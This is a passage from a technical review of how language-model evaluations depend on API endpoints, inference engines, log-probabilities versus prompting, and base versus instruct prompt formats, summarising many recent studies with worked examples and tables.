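| Average | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.05 |

The averages differ by 0.10 for "It" and 0.15 for "You", so S = (0.10 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.125.

If nothing changed between the weeks, it makes no difference which replies carry the label "week 1". The researcher can therefore run a permutation test, which shuffles the labels and recalculates S. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real division and its mirror image give an S of 0.125 or more, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the researcher concludes that the endpoint has changed. With three requests a week there would be only 20 divisions, and the p-value could not fall below 0.10 however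 large the change. With more requests there are soon too many divisions to try them all, so the software tries a random selection.

In this example the probability of "It" fell from about 61% to 55%. Someone who saw only the sampled word would need more than 1,100 replies from each week to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, made by training the models a little further, removing some of their weights, or adding random noise to the weights. The comparison below uses the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

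| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of replies | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities over algebra questions is their lower price. Log-probabilities were also much more sensitive to some kinds of change. They reliably revealed the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions did so only when one in sixteen was removed. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which uses less compute than ordinary fine-tuning and altered the weights far less.

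At this price, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months. They set a high threshold for an alarm and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints from seven providers. None were on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI runs itself. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, but about 150 of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models, so most of the alarms would have involved them even if they changed no more often than other models.

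These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four providers about earlier alarms. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The test cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware, and one alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the host converted tokens into text. The test would also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes replies shorter. A provider could defeat it by recognising the monitoring prompt and always returning the same stored numbers.

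### Detecting a substitute from text alone

When an endpoint returns only text, as most do, a company that hosts an open-weight model can save money by running a cheaper one under the same name. It might use a smaller model or a *quantised* copy of the advertised one, whose weights are stored with fewer digits to save memory. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of detecting such substitutions.

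Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. The models Cai and colleagues tested could usually name their family and developer, but gave their size correctly less than 5% of the time. A system prompt saying they were Llama often changed even the family they named. In earlier work, text classifiers that learned each model's style from examples could distinguish unrelated models about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues used four such classifiers to distinguish full-precision models from quantised copies, accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing.

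A more careful approach compares whole distributions of replies. *Model equality testing* collects many replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. The distributions differ if replies match more often within each source than across the two. With small models, this test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. A dishonest host can weaken the test by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, or by sending recognisable test prompts to the genuine model.

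Even an honest host has to choose a temperature, and it may also exclude unlikely tokens, add a system prompt or apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Each choice changes the text, so a test that compares the endpoint with one standard set-up may wrongly flag a host that is running exactly the weights it advertises. If the threshold is high enough to allow for all these set-ups, the test may miss real substitutions.

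Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two cases by looking at individual replies. Their method needs a local copy of the advertised model, so it works only for open-weight models. The copy assigns every token in a reply a surprisal, the negative of its log-probability. For each reply the method computes

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the model would expect at that point. Replies that the model wrote should score around zero, and few should score above 3.

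Legitimate settings tend to move all the scores together. For example, a higher temperature makes every reply a little more surprising. The method therefore sets one temperature for the whole batch to bring the sum of the scores as close to zero as possible. A substitute that answers one request in ten produces a few odd replies in an otherwise normal batch, and these remain after the adjustment. The method then counts the scores above 3 and compares the count with what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups.

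On the 26 endpoints that Mei and colleagues classed as honest, their test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then replaced 10% of 200 replies with text from a cheaper or older model. Detection depended heavily on the substitute and the length of the replies. With the main substitutes, the detection rate for replies from one Qwen model was 33% when they were short and 69% when they were long. For a Gemma model, the rates were 89% and 100%. The rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations they tried. Two rival tests, including an adapted form of model equality testing, detected none of the main substitutions among short replies when they had to allow for the same honest set-ups.

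Some results show how hard it is to define what is being tested. The method detected the previous release of the Qwen model 69% of the time in long replies when a third-party provider served it, but essentially never when the text came from the developer's own platform. It also flagged one endpoint, whose host openly adds a system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although there was no sign that the endpoint used the wrong weights. This is a false alarm if the customer wanted only the right weights, but not if they wanted the model's usual behaviour. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and similar penalties out of the list of honest set-ups, the false-alarm rate for the developer's own endpoint rose to 27% on short replies.

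### The same weights on different software

Researchers who download a model avoid silent updates, but they still have to choose an inference engine. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found 200 such engines. They ran five open-weight models on five popular engines, with Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They used the same weights, prompts, processor and 16-bit precision throughout, and had each model always pick the most likely token. Their benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

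| Model | GSM8K, lowest to highest score | GPQA, lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.5% to 90.8% | 34.8% to 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% to 84.5% | 22.2% to 25.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.7% to 91.8% | 40.2% to 45.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 61.9% to 78.5% | 27.3% to 35.9% |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.0% to 94.4% | 69.3% to 72.7% |

The largest gap, 16.6 percentage points, came mostly from default settings in one engine, Ollama. It added an extra start-of-text token to prompts the researchers had already prepared in full. Removing this token raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, and switching that off raised the score by 11.7 points. The penalty may have done so much harm because a worked solution has to repeat numbers from the question. Both settings are easy to correct once someone knows about them.

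The remaining differences come from rounding. Engines carry out the same calculations in different orders, reuse stored results from earlier prompts, and have different rules for ties between tokens. This usually changes a log-probability only slightly, but if two tokens are nearly tied, a slight change can alter which one comes first, and everything after it may then differ. Reasoning models write at length, so this has more chances to happen. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that changing only the component that computes attention, within a single engine, altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

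Most of these changes don't affect whether the final answer is correct, and some cancel out. With the DeepSeek model on GSM8K, Ollama and the reference gave different answers to 27% of the questions, but their scores differed by only 16.6 points. The choice of engine therefore matters more for a study of individual answers than for a study of averages. It can also affect safety results. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round its refusals, varied by 8.9 points between engines.

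Pape and colleagues ran every combination with twelve seeds, and most of the GSM8K and GPQA scores were identical each time. Repeating the experiment on one engine would not have exposed the problem, because an engine can give consistent scores that still differ from another engine's.

Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, tested smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on five software frameworks and six sets of questions. How much the scores changed depended on the model as much as on the software. The vLLM engine reproduced the reference scores of a Llama and a Gemma model almost exactly, but changed a Qwen model's by 2.5 points on average. Ollama changed the Llama model's scores by 5.5 points and the Gemma model's by 1. When each framework ran with its default settings, the framework itself accounted for about 39% of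 the variation in scores, and random sampling and the differences between default settings accounted for the rest.

Even so, Pape and colleagues found the same ranking of models as on the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and test. The exception was GPQA on the LMDeploy engine, where Qwen3 4B went from five questions ahead of the DeepSeek model to one question behind. The five models were mostly far apart, with reference scores on GSM8K from 78.5% to 94.4%, so this finding is weak evidence that rankings would hold on a leaderboard where a fraction of a point separates the leaders. But someone choosing between two models with very different scores can usually trust the comparison, even if neither exact score would hold on another engine.

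### The same model from different hosts

When researchers use an open-weight model through a hosting company, the host chooses the engine, precision, hardware and default settings. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 endpoints that serve OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Scores ranged from 41.5% to 51.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 80.5% to 86.2% on a programming test.

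Precision probably explains much of this. The six endpoints that used 8-bit numbers scored 9 points lower on the AIME, on average, than the 13 that used 16-bit numbers. The AIME has only 30 problems, so 9 points is about three of them. The hosts also differ in other ways that Gao and colleagues could not hold constant, so this is weaker evidence about precision than a test on one machine would be. Customers often can't check the precision. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI discloses it for each model.

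Hosts also differ in more practical ways. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that endpoints differed in maximum input length, speed and error reporting. They did not measure answer quality, but such differences can still distort a test. Some endpoints return an incorrect status code or an empty message when a request fails, and a script that does not check for this could mark the model wrong for a question it never answered.

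### What a study should record

Few papers report enough to reconstruct how the authors ran a model. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had run open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36% named the engine. Among the 5,638 code repositories on GitHub that they could inspect and that still contained code, 1,778 did not specify which software they needed. Pape and colleagues recommend different records for different kinds of access:

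| How the researchers ran the model | What to record |
|---|---|
| On hardware they control | Exact weights and precision; engine and version; processor; chat template; sampling settings; caching and other optimisations |
| Through a company's API | Provider; exact model name; dates of the requests; all settings; any version code in the response |
| Through a router, a service that passes requests to various hosts | Router and its rules; the host and model that answered each request; settings; whether the router could retry or switch to another model |

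For an API, the exact model name should identify a dated snapshot if one exists. If the provider offers only an alias, the date of each request is the best clue to which model produced the response.

How researchers collect and grade replies can affect scores even more than the engine does. Verma ran the same model on GSM8K with different limits on reply length. It scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 0.08% with a limit of 8, because the replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Verma then used three different rules to extract answers from one fixed set of replies, and the scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. A paper should therefore state the length limit, the share of replies that reached it, and the rule for extracting answers.

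Publishing the result for each question, and ideally the full replies, lets others score the answers by a different rule or see which ones changed on another engine. If the work takes several weeks, researchers can also send a fixed set of prompts at the beginning and end to check whether the model has changed. A few dozen one-token requests are enough if the endpoint returns log-probabilities. If it returns only text, researchers will need many more replies and may still miss a small change, but they should notice if a model that used to write out its reasoning has started to answer "[No]".

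## Token probabilities compared with asking the model

Language researchers study what a model has learned by comparing the probabilities it gives to different texts. Researchers who receive only text have to ask the model a question and read its answer instead. The two methods often disagree, and the probabilities are not always the better guide to what the model has learned.

### Scoring a sentence

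To score a sentence s, a researcher has the model read it and adds up the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it:

log P(s) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Researchers can measure the total probability a model assigns to a sentence without asking it a question or having it generate text. This total alone is a poor measure of grammaticality, because length and rare words also lower it. Researchers therefore usually compare the two sentences of a *minimal pair*, which differ in only one feature. The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total, and guessing would pass half of all items.

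Take "The keys to the cabinet are here" and the same sentence with "is". The verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" stands next to it. These log-probabilities are invented:

| Part of the sentence | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | −22.00 | −22.00 |
| are / is | −3.91 (probability 0.020) | −5.30 (probability 0.005) |
| here | −5.00 | −4.80 |
| Total | −30.91 | −32.10 |

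The opening words add the same amount to both totals, so they don't affect the comparison. At the verb, the model gives "are" four times the probability of the other verb. The last word reduces this ratio slightly, so the whole sentence is about 3.3 times as probable with "are".

Reading the probabilities once gives the 4:1 ratio. A researcher who could only sample continuations of "The keys to the cabinet" would find that, out of 1,000, about 20 start with "are" and 5 with "is". With counts this small, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 11. If both words were a thousand times less likely, the probabilities would still give a 4:1 ratio, but there would be about a 98% chance that none of the 1,000 samples started with either word.

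Sentence scores tend to favour the version with fewer tokens, because each extra token usually lowers the total. Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026) encountered this problem in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* when they tested the vocative, the form a Ukrainian name takes when the speaker addresses someone. The correct forms were on average 0.46 tokens longer than the incorrect ones, and the 19 open-weight models preferred the correct form in only 15.3% of pairs. Dividing each total by its number of tokens raised this to 32.3%, still well below chance. A model with extra training on Ukrainian reached 95.0% by the same measure, so length cannot be the main reason for the others' failure. Dividing by the number of tokens also lowered the average score on subject–verb agreement from 95.1% to 88.6%.

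### Hu and Levy's four experiments

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tests whether asking a model about language gives the same result as reading its probabilities. To answer a question about a sentence, a model has to know the grammar, understand the question and connect it to the sentence. If it did this perfectly, it would give "are" and "is" the same probabilities when asked which word comes next after "The keys to the cabinet" as when given only those words.

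| Task | Material | Direct method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a sentence's last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Probability of the actual word | Which word comes next? |
| Choose between two words | 395 pairs, such as an archer releasing an "arrow" or an "interview" | Compare the words' probabilities | Which word is more likely? |
| Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs | Compare the sentences' probabilities | Is this a good sentence? |
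| Choose the better sentence | The same 735 pairs | The same comparison | Which sentence is better? |

They asked each question as a simple question, as an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and in a longer form with more words between the sentence and the answer. They measured these answers as probabilities too, for example by comparing "Yes" with "No", so sampling noise cannot explain the differences. The six models were three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion weights, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. All but one had some training on instructions.

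The direct method nearly always gave the best results. The exceptions were in the two tasks about words, where some models did as well or better when asked. Models that performed above chance also did better when they were given both sentences than when they were asked to judge each alone. The correlation between the methods weakened as the task and the wording became less like next-word prediction.

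Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar does not show that a model lacks the grammar. Other researchers had inferred such a lack from the replies of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But Hu and Levy's experiments used only three wordings and no worked examples, which might have helped the models answer. In a small test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 chose the better sentence about 80% of the time when asked and 60% when measured directly by token probabilities. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may score an isolated Chinese sentence poorly.

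### Larger and newer models

The advantage of direct measurement depends on the model's size. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared the two methods on 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion weights, while asking was more accurate for models at or above that size. Larger models can probably handle the question itself better.

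The methods still disagreed about individual sentences. Two methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of items by chance, so Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They found a κ of around 0.25, which in the 90% example would mean agreement on about 86.5% of items.

Babarytskyi and colleagues asked 19 models to compare 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences labelled A and B, then repeated the comparisons with the order swapped. Ten models almost always chose the same letter, so they chose the same sentence both times in fewer than 5% of pairs. Only four, all instruct models, passed the 60% threshold the researchers had set in advance. For three of these, the difference between asking and direct measurement was not statistically significant, and for the fourth, direct measurement was modestly better.

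The base version of Gemma 3 12B shows how much results depend on how researchers score the answers. When asked to pick the correct sentence in each pair, it scored 84.6%, yet it chose the same sentence in both orders for only 19% of pairs. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute the high score to the model's preference for one position. That may be too harsh, because they averaged the log-probability margins over both orders. Suppose a preference for "A" adds 3 to the margin and the grammar adds 0.5 in favour of the correct sentence. The correct sentence then has a margin of 3.5 when it comes first and −2.5 when it comes second. The model picks "A" both times, but the average of 0.5 still favours the correct sentence. A researcher who asked once per pair and read only the letter would have got the right answer about 60% of the time.

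Measuring token probabilities directly works poorly for some tasks. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) studied scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all", and nearly all the models it tested scored lower by direct measurement than when asked. Other tasks give researchers no probabilities to compare. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) tested whether models take an ambiguous "he" to mean John or Bill. The word "he" has only one probability, whichever man it refers to, so the researchers had to ask the models.

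### Whether models can report their own probabilities

If a model could look up its own probabilities, asking it would be a good substitute for measuring them. A match between its answers and its probabilities would not prove that it can, because any two competent models tend to prefer the same sentences. Song and colleagues therefore compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of very similar models, including models of the same design whose training started from different random numbers. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model.

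They found no such advantage. In the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and the near-twins' probabilities matched its answers about as well. The result was the same when the models chose the next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models also did no better than chance at judging their own sampling temperature.

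In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for a different kind of self-knowledge. They asked models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, to predict features of their own output, such as a particular word in a reply, without reasoning first. On average, the models predicted their own output better than other models did. But the other models were not nearly identical to the ones they were predicting, so the advantage could come from ordinary differences between models, which Song and colleagues had controlled for. Predicting one's next few words is also a different task from reporting the probability of a sentence.

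Hu and Levy's finding has therefore held only in part. For large models, measuring token probabilities directly is no longer more accurate than asking the model, but the model's answers still reflect those probabilities poorly, at least in open-weight models with up to 405 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on closed models that return only text.

### Stated confidence and measured probability

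Michaelov and colleagues give the example of doctors who use a model for diagnosis and would want to know how likely its answer is to be right. A closed service doesn't show them the probability the model assigns to the diagnosis. They can ask the model for a percentage, but it isn't guaranteed to match that probability.

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely the stated confidence of 30 open-weight models matched their token probabilities. On eight sets of questions with fixed answer options, each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the rating with the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, so the ratings were a very poor guide to which answers had high probabilities.

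Part of the reason is that ratings and probabilities often bunch together near the top of the scale. When Zhang and colleagues averaged both measures for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.26 for base models and almost zero for instruct models. Adding criticism or approval to the prompt could raise the ratings without bringing them closer to the probabilities. Neither measure is necessarily a good estimate of whether the answer is correct, and post-training can change how well both work.

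The measured probability also depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the prompt, using five instruct models and four sets of questions. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which adjusts for length. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. A bare question probably makes other forms of reply, such as a full sentence, more likely, which lowers the probability of a short answer even when the model has no competing answer.

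Kim and Kang then calculated how often each measure would rank a correct answer above a wrong one:

| Measure | Correct answer ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70.2% |
| Token probability after a bare question | 56.8% |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 75.7% |

Stated confidence does better than the first measurement and worse than the second, although the answers are the same. A paper that reports a model's "token probability" for an answer should therefore include the exact text that came before the answer.

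Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when an answer can be worded in several ways, because the model splits the probability between wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". For open questions, Zhang and colleagues sampled five replies, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how uncertain the model was between groups. This method requires sampling even when researchers have full access to the probabilities.

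### When the answer is what matters

People who use an assistant read its answers rather than its token probabilities, so a company that wants one to check Ukrainian grammar should test the model's answers. Babarytskyi and colleagues tested an instruct model called Lapa, which gave the correct sentence the higher probability in 88.6% of pairs but scored 98.6% when asked. The probability score would underestimate how well Lapa proofreads.

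But the 98.6% also averages over both orders, and Lapa chose the same sentence both times in only 57% of pairs. In the rest, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. A user who asked once would have got the right answer about 78% of the time. For this purpose, the company needs to know how accurate single answers are in the format its users will see.

A company that wants the model to write letters cares instead about whether it addresses customers correctly. Lapa gave the correct form of address the higher probability in only 58% of pairs. Comparing these probabilities is closer to the task than quizzing the model on grammar, but the best test would be to have it write letters and count the mistakes. Researchers usually compute sentence probabilities without the chat template and instructions that an assistant receives, so this method too measures the model in an unusual situation.

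Hu and Levy also see value in asking the model. Researchers can ask questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, and experts in other fields can do so without much technical skill. Measuring probabilities directly is better for finding out whether a model has learned a pattern that its answers may not show.

### Which APIs return log-probabilities

Outside researchers could once use some closed models to get the probability of each token in any text they chose. In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues wrote that they knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and AI21's Jurassic-1 that had offered probabilities for user-chosen tokens. In 2023, OpenAI's chat models returned no token probabilities at all, so Hu and Levy left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their study. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI removed the option to get the log-probability of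 any chosen token from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

Some APIs later began to return the most likely tokens at each position. Cai and colleagues listed what providers offered in March 2025, and Chauvin and colleagues tested endpoints later that year through OpenRouter, a router for more than 60 providers. These are the numbers of tokens for which each provider returned log-probabilities:

| Provider | Cai and colleagues, March 2025 | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 |
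|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 20 |
| xAI | Not listed | 8 |
| Google Vertex AI | 5 | Not reported |
| Microsoft Azure, Fireworks AI | Not listed | 5 |
| Together AI, Cohere | 1 | Not reported |
| Nebius AI | None | 20 |
| Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock | None | Not reported |

Chauvin and colleagues found that 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered their test request returned log-probabilities when asked. This is a share of endpoints, not of models or users, and many of the endpoints served open-weight models.

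Such lists go out of date quickly, as the entries for Nebius suggest. The rules can also depend on how a model is accessed. In September 2025 OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. OpenAI's GPT-6 models return no log-probabilities when reasoning is on. Researchers should send a test request to the exact endpoint they intend to use.

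A list of the top 20 tokens can also leave out the token a researcher wants to measure. In the cabinet example, "is" has a probability of 0.005 and could easily rank below twentieth. The researcher would then know only that its probability is no higher than the lowest on the list. To score a complete sentence they had written, they would need the probability of every word in it, but these lists normally cover only the tokens the model generates.

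A setting called *logit bias* once offered a way round this. It adds a number b to the logit of a chosen token, which can lift the token onto the list. If the API reports the altered probability p′, the original probability is

p = p′ / (p′ + (1 − p′)eᵇ)

With a bias of 5, the probability of "is" would rise from 0.005 to about 0.427, and researchers could use the formula to recover the original 0.005. By repeating this for other tokens, they could reconstruct the whole distribution, which can also reveal facts about a model's architecture. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted the bias setting after researchers demonstrated this.

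### Reasoning before the answer

Even if a provider returned log-probabilities for a reasoning model's answer, they would not show how likely the model was to give that answer. By the time the model writes it, the hidden reasoning is part of the text it has read. To get the probability of answer a to question q, one has to add up the contributions of every possible piece of reasoning r:

P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

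An API would return only the last factor, for the one piece of reasoning the model happened to produce. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer A in 70% of runs and to B in the other 30%, and the model then writes the answer it reached with a probability of 0.99. In every run, the API would return 0.99 for the answer reached, but the actual probability of A is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70.

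Turning reasoning off does not solve the problem, because the model may choose differently without it. Naphade and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and averaged ten runs to estimate what it chose after reasoning. The distribution of its immediate choices was noticeably different. When they asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would eventually choose, its predictions were closer to those estimates.

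The researcher therefore has to run the question many times, with new reasoning each time. If one answer has nearly all the probability at the end of each run, log-probabilities hardly reduce the number of runs needed, because a probability of 0.99 for "A" gives little more information than the letter itself.

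## Giving a base model and an instruct model the same test

Researchers who can run both a base model and the instruct model made from it can try to measure what post-training changed, but it is difficult to write a prompt that tests both fairly. A base model answers a question only if an answer is a likely continuation of the text, while an instruct model has been trained to answer inside its chat template. A prompt that works well for one model can therefore work badly for the other.

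In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of various texts to continue. The base models carried on writing. The instruct models tended to treat the text as a problem, summarising it, rating it or answering questions in it, so the researchers had to add a system prompt asking for a continuation. This made the outputs comparable, but it meant that the base and instruct models had received different prompts.

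### One question in three forms

Suppose the test question is "What is the capital of Australia?", with the options A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Melbourne and D. Perth. A researcher could write it out in three ways:

| Form | What the model reads | Base model's likely continuation | Instruct model's likely continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot question (no worked examples) | The question and its options | An answer, a fifth option or another quiz question | Usually an answer |
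| Few-shot document | Several questions about other capitals, each followed by "Answer:" and the right letter, then this question and "Answer:" | A letter | A letter |
| Templated chat | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn | Depends on whether the model met these markers in training | An answer, perhaps in a full sentence |

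The few-shot document is usually the best choice for a base model, but it only suits tasks that have worked examples. To find out how base models describe themselves, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead gave them the opening words of a self-description to complete.

Base models differ in how they handle a chat template. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. Alibaba's Qwen team describes the later Qwen3.5-9B-Base as "pre-trained only", but it trained the model's chat markers to work with the official template.

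### Scoring by probability or by text

The researcher also has to decide what counts as the model's answer. One method reads the probabilities of the four letters as the next token and takes the highest. Another lets the model write and grades the text. These invented probabilities for the next token show how the methods can disagree:

| Next token | Base model, zero-shot question | Instruct model, templated chat |
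|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.42 | 0.92 |

If only the letters count, the base model gives B 0.30 / 0.58, or 52%, of the probability, so it passes. The instruct model gives B only 0.02 / 0.08, or 25%, and its top letter is A, so it fails. But suppose that "anything else" is nearly always "The" for the instruct model, which then writes "The capital is Canberra", while the base model writes more quiz questions. If the models are graded on the text they write, the instruct model is right about 94% of the time and the base model 30%. A few worked examples would move most of the base model's remaining 42% onto the letters, and asking the instruct model to reply with one letter would have much the same effect.

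Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, found reversals of this sort with real models. They asked models to predict whether shoppers would use a coupon or voucher, and read the probability of "YES" either straight away or after the model had written a few sentences of reasoning. The table compares a starting model with a version trained to give reasons for such predictions. The scores are AUCs, so random guessing would score 0.5.

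| Task | Starting model, immediate | Trained model, immediate | Starting model, after reasoning | Trained model, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery coupons, Southeast Asia | 0.591 | 0.721 | 0.613 | 0.584 |
| Online vouchers, Southeast Asia | 0.637 | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.558 |
| Grocery campaigns, United States | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.747 | 0.698 |

The trained model scores higher than the starting model on all three tasks by immediate probability and lower on all three after reasoning, although some of the gaps are small. Kraisingkorn and colleagues call the starting model a base, but it already had its own format for reasoning and was probably an instruct model. Their result therefore shows that the scoring method can reverse a ranking, but not how it affects true base models.

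### Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of training

Many studies give each model the format that suits it. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared seven base–instruct pairs at continuing conversations. The base models read the dialogue as plain text, and the instruct models also got instructions to continue it as the user. This is a sensible way to find out which model is more useful for the job. But the prompts differ as well as the weights, so part of any difference in results could come from the prompts, although the paper states that comparing matched pairs isolates the effect of instruction tuning.

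Researchers can also isolate the template's effect by running the instruct model both with and without it. Maczan (2026) did this in *As a Language Model* with eight pairs of base and instruct models of up to 9 billion weights, asking questions such as what it feels like to be the model. Another model judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or a claim to experience ("I feel").

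| Model and format | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies that claim experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruct, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruct, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The rate of disclaimers rises by 41 percentage points from the top row to the bottom. Changing the weights while keeping plain text accounts for 24 of these points, and adding the template accounts for the other 17. More surprisingly, the instruct models made claims of experience almost three times as often as the base models when both were given plain text. A study that gave each model its usual format would instead have found a fall from 5.5% in the base models to 1% in the instruct models, and might have concluded that post-training suppresses such claims.

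The 17 points still depend on training, because post-training taught the model how to respond after the template's markers. Maczan did not test the base model with the template, which a complete crossing of models and formats would include. If the base model stayed at 12% with the template, that would show that the markers have no effect without post-training. The comparison would be meaningless with a model like Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which produces gibberish in this condition.

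*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) found an even larger effect of the template in OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model. With the template, the final instruct model referred to itself as an AI in the first person in 33.8% of its continuations. Without the template, it did so in only 5.2%, close to the base model's 1.8%. A researcher who tested this instruct model only on plain text would have missed most of what post-training did to its self-descriptions. Since users of an assistant always get the template, plain-text results may be weak evidence of what those users see.

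Plain text is still useful for a controlled comparison, and instruct models can often work acceptably without a chat template. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, report that instruction-tuned Qwen3 models give reasonable output in either format. *LLM DNA* (2025), which identifies related models from their replies, was 1–3% more accurate when its instruct models ran without templates. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the template lowered accuracy on mathematics questions for all six models tested, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

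Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) also used plain text for the main results of *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They gave models transcripts of psychology experiments and measured the probability the models assigned to each participant's actual responses. The instruct models predicted these responses better without their templates, with the largest difference for Qwen3, so the missing template can't explain why they did worse than the base models in the main results. But this check doesn't rule out every effect of format, because a transcript is the kind of document that suits a base model.

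Changing the prompt format can change the size of a difference between base and instruct models without changing its direction. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely models' preferences matched a reference ranking. Qwen2.5's instruct models matched the ranking better than its base models at every size, with or without the chat template. But the template made the average margin much larger for two of the instruct models, so an estimate of how much post-training changed them would depend on whether the template was used.

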